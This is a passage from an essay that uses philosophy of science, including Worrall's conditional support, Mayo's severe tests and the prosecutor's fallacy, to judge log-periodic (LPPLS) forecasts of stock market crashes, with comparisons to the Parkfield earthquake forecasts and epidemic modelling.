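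Advance forecasts of crashes are still useful even though the LPPLS formula is public and anyone can count its parameters, because Akaike's estimate is reliable only under conditions that price data break, such as independent residuals. The parameter count also leaves out the choices of window, price scale and crash definition, which outsiders often cannot see. Hitchcock and Sober's argument therefore favours prediction here, since inspecting the method cannot rule out overfitting. They suggest that fitting known data is defective only when the method fails to guard against overfitting, so a fit whose false positive rate the analyst has measured would be less open to this objection.

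### Data used to build the theory

John Worrall rejects the idea that new evidence counts for more because it is new. What matters to him is whether a theory needed the data to fix something it had left open. Worrall (2006), in *Theory-Confirmation and History*, uses the wave theory of light, which does not specify the wavelength of light from a sodium lamp. A physicist can find it by shining the light through two slits a distance d apart onto a screen at distance D. If the first bright fringe lies a distance X from the central one, the wavelength is

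λ = dX/√(X² + D²)

With this value the theory matches the measured fringe. The measurement is conclusive evidence for that wavelength if you already accept the wave theory, but it is no evidence for the theory if you doubt it, because a different measurement would have given a different wavelength. Worrall calls this conditional support. He points out that a creationist can match the fossil record in the same way, by supposing that God put fossil-like patterns in the rocks.

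A theory earns unconditional support when it gets something right that the data did not fix. For example, once a two-slit experiment has fixed the wavelength in a wave theory, the theory also predicts where the fringes will fall in a one-slit experiment, and that prediction could be wrong. Unconditional support can also come from a fact that follows from the theory's central idea. In Copernicus's system, Mars sometimes seems to move backwards because the Earth overtakes it. Ptolemy, who put the Earth at the centre, had to add an extra circle to Mars's path to get the same effect.

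A log-periodic power law singularity (LPPLS) curve fitted to one crash has only conditional support, because the analyst estimates all seven parameters from the same prices that the curve then matches. The fit gives the best parameter values if prices follow an LPPLS curve, but it gives no reason to think that prices do. Using the same fit to forecast the next two months would test the curve against prices that were not used to estimate it.

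Worrall's criterion also allows old crashes to count as evidence. Astronomers knew the details of Mercury's orbit long before Einstein explained them, and the orbit still supports general relativity because Einstein did not use it to build the theory. The crash of 1929 could likewise test the LPPLS model if nobody had used that crash to choose the formula, the parameter ranges or the filter. That is hard to guarantee for any famous crash.

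### Severe tests

Mayo (1996), in *Severe Tests and Novel Evidence*, argues that a hypothesis gains support by passing a severe test, meaning one it would probably have failed if it were false, whether or not the evidence is novel. Her opening example is the 1993 World Trade Center bombing. Within a day, nineteen callers had claimed responsibility, all after the first news reports, and few people believed them. Investigators also worked from known evidence, and an identification number on a piece of the van's chassis led them to the man who had rented it. A false claim by phone would have sounded much like a true one, whereas the number was unlikely to lead to the wrong van.

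In crash fitting, the corresponding question is how often a fitted curve would pass the test if the prices contained no log-periodic pattern. The usual residual test is not severe, since most of Grobys's pattern-free series passed it. The filter of Lin and colleagues rejected nearly all their simulated series, so it is a severe test against that type of random price, but it is much less severe against windows chosen because a crash followed.

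New data do not guarantee a severe test either. A sealed forecast of gold in 2009 could not fail, because its window was still open when the forecasters scored it. Mayo also quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg, who noted that a theorist may adjust a theory to fit known results, but an experimenter may also know what the theory predicts. A forecaster who decides afterwards whether a price fall counts as the end of a bubble can likewise fit the result to the prediction.

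Worrall doubts that Mayo's approach covers the interesting cases in science. In one of her examples, a teacher adds up a class's test scores to find the average. Mayo says the average passes a maximally severe test, even though the teacher built it from the scores, because it is certain to be correct. Worrall replies that calculating an average does not test a hypothesis. For a single crash, the two accounts lead to much the same conclusion. Suppose simulations showed that chance alone would produce a fit as good as the one before the October 1987 crash only once in 1,000 tries. That would be good evidence for the curve. It would be much weaker evidence that traders were imitating one another, because any other process that produces the same curve would pass the same test.

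### Does the imitation mechanism help?

Keynes's argument implies that a modest fit is more convincing when a mechanism gives a good independent reason to expect the curve. Laloux and colleagues wrote in 1999 that a new phenomenon needs either a strong theoretical argument or compelling experimental evidence, and that log-periodic crashes had neither. Just before their article went to press, they received the derivation by Johansen, Ledoit and Sornette and added a note that the oscillations in that model were no surprise, since they were "built-in by hand".

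The objection concerns the network of traders described in *Testing for financial crashes using the Log Periodic Power Law model*. The network starts as two linked traders. A diamond, with four links and two new traders at its side corners, replaces the link. Each of the four links is then replaced in the same way, and the process repeats. After ten rounds there are about a million links. The two original traders have 1,024 neighbours each, while three-quarters of all traders have only two.

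This network looks the same when zoomed out by a whole round, but not by half a round. As imitation approaches its critical strength, the market's sensitivity repeats a pattern each time the remaining distance to that strength shrinks by a fixed factor, and the cosine of a logarithm describes this repetition. A regular grid of traders has no such preferred factor and gives a smooth power law, so the oscillations come from the choice of network.

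Laloux and colleagues' remark is not a refutation, because every derivation depends on its assumptions. It would be much weaker if someone showed that real traders form such a network, or if the network determined a number that could be tested against prices. In the standard model of a magnet on the diamond network, the scaling factor is about 1.68. If imitation strengthens steadily, that implies ω = 2π/ln 1.68, or about 12.1. Johansen and Sornette's fits centre on 6.36, which corresponds to a factor of 2.7. The mismatch does not disprove the theory, because the diamond network need not describe a market literally, but it means that ω has to be estimated from prices.

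The rule that the expected price never falls during a bubble does not depend on the network and is the theory's closest counterpart to the backward motion of Mars. Brée and Joseph found that 18 of 30 fits broke the rule, and concluded that the mechanism could not underlie those fits. Enforcing the rule did not make the forecasts reliable. They cite a study by Graf von Bothmer and Meister, who used three-year windows of the Dow between 1912 and 2000 and allowed only fits that obeyed the rule and had ω between 7 and 13. These fits gave a warning in only 65 of the 229 windows that were followed by a crash within a year.

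The same price shapes also have rival explanations. Laloux and colleagues suggested that volatility may rise systematically before a crash, which could make the oscillations appear to accelerate without any critical point.

Even a model with a well-established mechanism may not predict when a turning point will come. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, epidemiologists understood how infection spreads far better than anyone understands bubbles. Mario Castro and colleagues (2020) fitted a model of infection and lockdown to Spanish case counts. While cases were still rising, the researchers could not determine when the peak would come or whether the lockdown would stop the spread. They had the same problem with artificial data that contained no errors.

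A simple epidemic curve shows why. Suppose the total number of cases follows

N(t) = K/(1 + e^(−r(t − t_m)))

where K is the final total, r is the early growth rate and t_m is the day on which new cases peak. Long before the peak, this is almost exactly Ke^(−r·t_m) × e^(rt). The data then determine r and the product Ke^(−r·t_m), but not K and t_m separately. If cases double every three days, an epidemic ten times as large peaks ten days later and looks the same at the start. The LPPLS critical time t_c is poorly determined for a similar reason, and a better theory of imitation would not by itself change that.

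### The claim of universality in Tehran

Physicists call behaviour universal when very different systems share it near a critical point. If bubbles were universal in this sense, parameter values from New York would apply to any other market and could be tested there. *Universal Dynamics of Financial Bubbles in Isolated Markets* (December 2025) claims this universality for the Tehran Stock Exchange, which sanctions largely cut off from foreign investors. Its evidence is two bubbles, which ended in 2020 and 2023.

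The fitted values of m were 0.46 and about 0.20, both inside Johansen and Sornette's range of 0.15 to 0.51. That is weak evidence, because two values drawn uniformly at random between 0.1 and 0.9 would both fall inside that range 20% of the time. The fitted values of ω were 9.9 and about 9, both above Johansen and Sornette's range of 4.8 to 7.9. They count as typical only under the wider range of 6 to 13.

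The study also states that the crashes could have been anticipated from earlier data, but its main fits for 2020 use prices up to 9 August, the day of the crash. Four windows gave critical times between 3 and 22 September, 25 to 44 days after the crash. In three of them m was exactly 0.1, probably the edge of the search grid. The value of 0.46 comes from the fourth window, whose start date the study justified with Demos and Sornette's rule.

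To check the oscillations separately, the study subtracted the fitted trend and compared the strongest cycle in what remained with the strongest cycles in 100 artificial series for each of four kinds of noise. The cycles were significant against independent noise and noise with long memory, but not against noise in which each deviation partly carries over to the next day (p = 0.27 for 2020 and 0.13 for 2023) or noise with frequent extreme values (0.19 and 0.16). The comparison with carry-over noise is the most relevant, because deviations of prices from a curve do carry over. The strongest cycles also had frequencies of 1.28 and 1.19, far from the fitted ω of 9.9 and 9. If those frequencies are in cycles rather than radians, they correspond to 8.0 and 7.5, still below the fitted values. The study nevertheless concludes that the tests confirm log-periodic behaviour in both bubbles.

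Prices in Tehran also accelerated for other reasons. To help cover its deficit, the government urged citizens to buy shares. The currency was losing value, and savers bought shares to protect against inflation. A 5% daily limit on price changes left buyers in queues, so a rise that might have taken one day could spread over several. A study of two bubbles cannot separate these influences from imitation among traders, and both bubbles were chosen because they had burst.

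### The prosecutor's fallacy

Ecologists have had the same difficulty with warning signs of collapse in lakes, reefs and animal populations. As a system approaches a tipping point, its fluctuations should grow larger and take longer to fade. Many researchers looked for these signs in records of systems that had collapsed. In 2012, Carl Boettiger and Alan Hastings simulated systems that collapsed by chance and found that the standard statistics gave false alarms unusually often. A system that collapses by chance tends to have drifted away from its normal state just beforehand, and that drift can look like a warning sign.

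They called this a form of the prosecutor's fallacy. Suppose one person in a million shares the DNA profile found at a crime scene. In a country of 60 million, about 60 people would match, so a match alone is far from proof of guilt. A prosecutor commits the fallacy by saying that a matching suspect has a one-in-a-million chance of being innocent.

In crash research, the equivalent mistake is to confuse how often the pattern precedes a crash with how often a crash follows the pattern. By Brée and Joseph's count, the pattern preceded 7 of 11 Hang Seng crashes, or 64%. How often a crash follows the pattern depends mostly on the false alarm rate, as with the bubble index built from *The Economist*. If crashes begin in 18% of years and the pattern also appears in 5% of calm years, a crash follows the pattern 74% of the time. If the pattern appears in 64% of calm years, a crash follows it 18%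 of the time, which is just the overall crash rate. Estimating the false alarm rate requires analysing calm periods with the same settings, because additional crashes provide no information about it.

### Leaving one episode out

A series of similar events can look more regular than it is. Between 1857 and 1966, six earthquakes of about magnitude 6 struck near Parkfield, California, on the San Andreas fault. The average gap was 22 years, and the steady movement of the fault was a plausible mechanism. In 1985 the seismologists William Bakun and Allan Lindh forecast that the next one would come before 1993, but it came on 28 September 2004.

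The 1934 earthquake came only 12 years after the previous one. Bakun and Lindh treated it as early, which left the others almost evenly spaced and made the forecast look precise. Predicting each gap from the average of the other four makes the forecast look much less precise.

| Earthquakes | Gap in years | Predicted from the other four gaps | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1857 to 1881 | 24 | 21 | 3 |
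| 1881 to 1901 | 20 | 22 | −2 |
| 1901 to 1922 | 21 | 22 | −1 |
| 1922 to 1934 | 12 | 24 | −12 |
| 1934 to 1966 | 32 | 19 | 13 |

The typical error is about 8 years. If the gaps are independent and normally distributed, the 95% range for the next gap is about 0 to 44 years, so the next earthquake could have come at any time up to 2010. This forecast would have been right but of little use for planning.

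Crash researchers could test the LPPLS model in the same way.

1. Set one crash aside.
2. Use the others to choose the ranges of m and ω, the filter and the rule for where a window starts.
3. Apply these choices unchanged to the missing bubble, with prices that stop well before its peak.
4. Repeat for every crash and count the hits.

The fitting window must end before the peak. In four of Brée and Joseph's 11 best Hang Seng fits, whose windows ended at the peak, the critical time was one day after the last price, the earliest date possible. The choice of window determined that date, so its closeness to the peak is not evidence of a successful forecast.

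A held-out test should leave out the whole episode, including other markets that crashed at the same time. Brée and Joseph list 18 bubbles with downward-sloping fits, of which five ended in 1994 and five in 1997. Holding out Hong Kong's 1997 crash but training on the crashes in Indonesia, Mexico and Peru that year would leave much of the same event in the training data.

### Shared parameters and calm periods

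Several episodes can also show whether m and ω really are common to all bubbles. Let τ be the standard deviation of the true ω from one bubble to the next, and s the error in estimating ω from a single bubble. Universality means that τ is small. The best estimate for a new bubble gives its own fitted value the weight

τ²/(τ² + s²)

and gives the rest to the average of the other bubbles. With τ = 1 and s = 2, the new bubble's own prices get a weight of only 0.2. Most of the information about ω then comes from elsewhere, and the new prices can test it, just as one slit tests a wavelength measured with two. If τ is large, the other bubbles have little to offer. The best Hang Seng fits have ω anywhere from 1.45 to 18.35, so either τ or s must be large.

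Fitting the curve only to bubbles that burst cannot show whether it distinguishes rises that end in a crash from other steep rises. Greenwood, Shleifer and You studied a fairer sample of 40 doublings in US industry share prices, which were not chosen by their outcome. Of these, 21 led to a crash within two years and 19 did not. An analyst could fit the curve to each industry using only prices up to the date the industry met the doubling rule. If the pattern appeared clearly more often in the 21 than in the 19, the model would have identified something beyond the size of the rise.
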